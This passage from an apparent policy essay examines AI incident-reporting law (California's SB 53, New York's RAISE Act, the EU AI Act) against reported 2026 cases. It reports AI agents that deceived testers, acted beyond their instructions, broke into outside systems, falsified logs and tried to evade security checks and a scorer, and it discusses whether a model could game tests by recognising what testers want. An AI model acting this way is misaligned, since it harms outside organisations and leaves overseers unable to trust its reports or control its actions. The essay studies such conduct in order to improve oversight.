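In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment tests, and it confirmed the decision on 28 September. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

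OpenAI had acted differently in April 2025, when it released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. It promised afterwards to let such doubts block a release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it meant this, though by then it was also under pressure from the July attack.

Both models of risk support the decision. On the hazard model, an agent that exceeds its instructions is an unreliable product, and the fault matters more if customers will leave it to work alone. On the adversary model, developers have reason to doubt good test results but can take bad ones seriously, since a system trying to look safe would be unlikely to deceive its testers so visibly. The decision is harder when a later model passes. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, but the low score alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI had corrected the fault or the model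 had become better at recognising what testers wanted.

Cancelling a release also protects only the people outside the company who would have used the model. The July attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A more relevant safeguard is the alignment evaluation OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra, which can stop staff from using a new model internally.

### Which model the law encodes

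California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
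- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

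Three of these definitions depend on harm, as do the rules of the incident databases. The one about deception does not, and it comes directly from the adversary model. The definitions largely leave out near misses, which matter a great deal to safety engineers. If an agent left its test environment through an open connection without hiding anything or hurting anyone, its developer would not have to report it. Legislators had considered a broader law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

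The law's planning duties go further than its reporting duties. Large developers must publish how they manage the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific deadlines.

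| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Did the July 2026 incident trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state said no, but this is open to argument |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds, once the developer reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours | No, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
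| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Uncertain, because the main model was never on the market |

In California, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In July, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had been more cautious in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the three definitions based on harm did not apply, but were less sure about the one based on deception. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They also thought the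 exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. News reports that the law excludes such evaluations altogether are therefore too broad. The requirement to demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to meet.

Evidence published after the official spoke strengthens the case for deception, because it includes the false log entries and the agents' efforts to evade automatic security checks. Some doubt remains, since their efforts were mostly aimed at fooling a scorer that did not exist. As for catastrophic risk, the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of conduct. It is still uncertain whether this made mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss materially more likely. Cotra would probably say it did, and Khlaaf would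 probably disagree. California has in effect made a reporting duty depend on a question that researchers need incident reports to answer. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection more generally.

New York's version would reduce this problem only slightly. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. They would still need a reasonable belief, though not proof, that the deception increased catastrophic risk.

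In Europe, the AI Act may not apply to the attack. The duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, The Next Web points out, and the main model in the attack was an internal one. That argument may not cover everything, since some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The Act also exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing. The European Commission nevertheless sent both OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies,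 and formal investigations could open that month or in January.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by the European think tank cep, notes that independent accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified operations. The NTSB likewise investigated Uber's car in 2018, although it was still a test vehicle.

Outsiders would have learned little even from a report that California required. Such a report has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. It is also exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. OpenAI published more than that on 21 July, the day after it discovered the attack and sooner than any of these deadlines required. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the week in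 which OpenAI was unaware of the attack, or brought the warning signs in May to anyone's attention.

Arnold and Llerena would require short reports on a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and failures of safety or security, whether or not they cause harm. The law would then cover the hazard model's near misses. It could also overwhelm regulators, since OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of unexpected episodes by September. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a system enters an outside organisation's computers without permission, falsifies its logs or disables its monitoring. Investigators can usually establish these facts from records, and the rule would have covered the July attack and Anthropic's break-ins without anyone having to decide what the agents intended.
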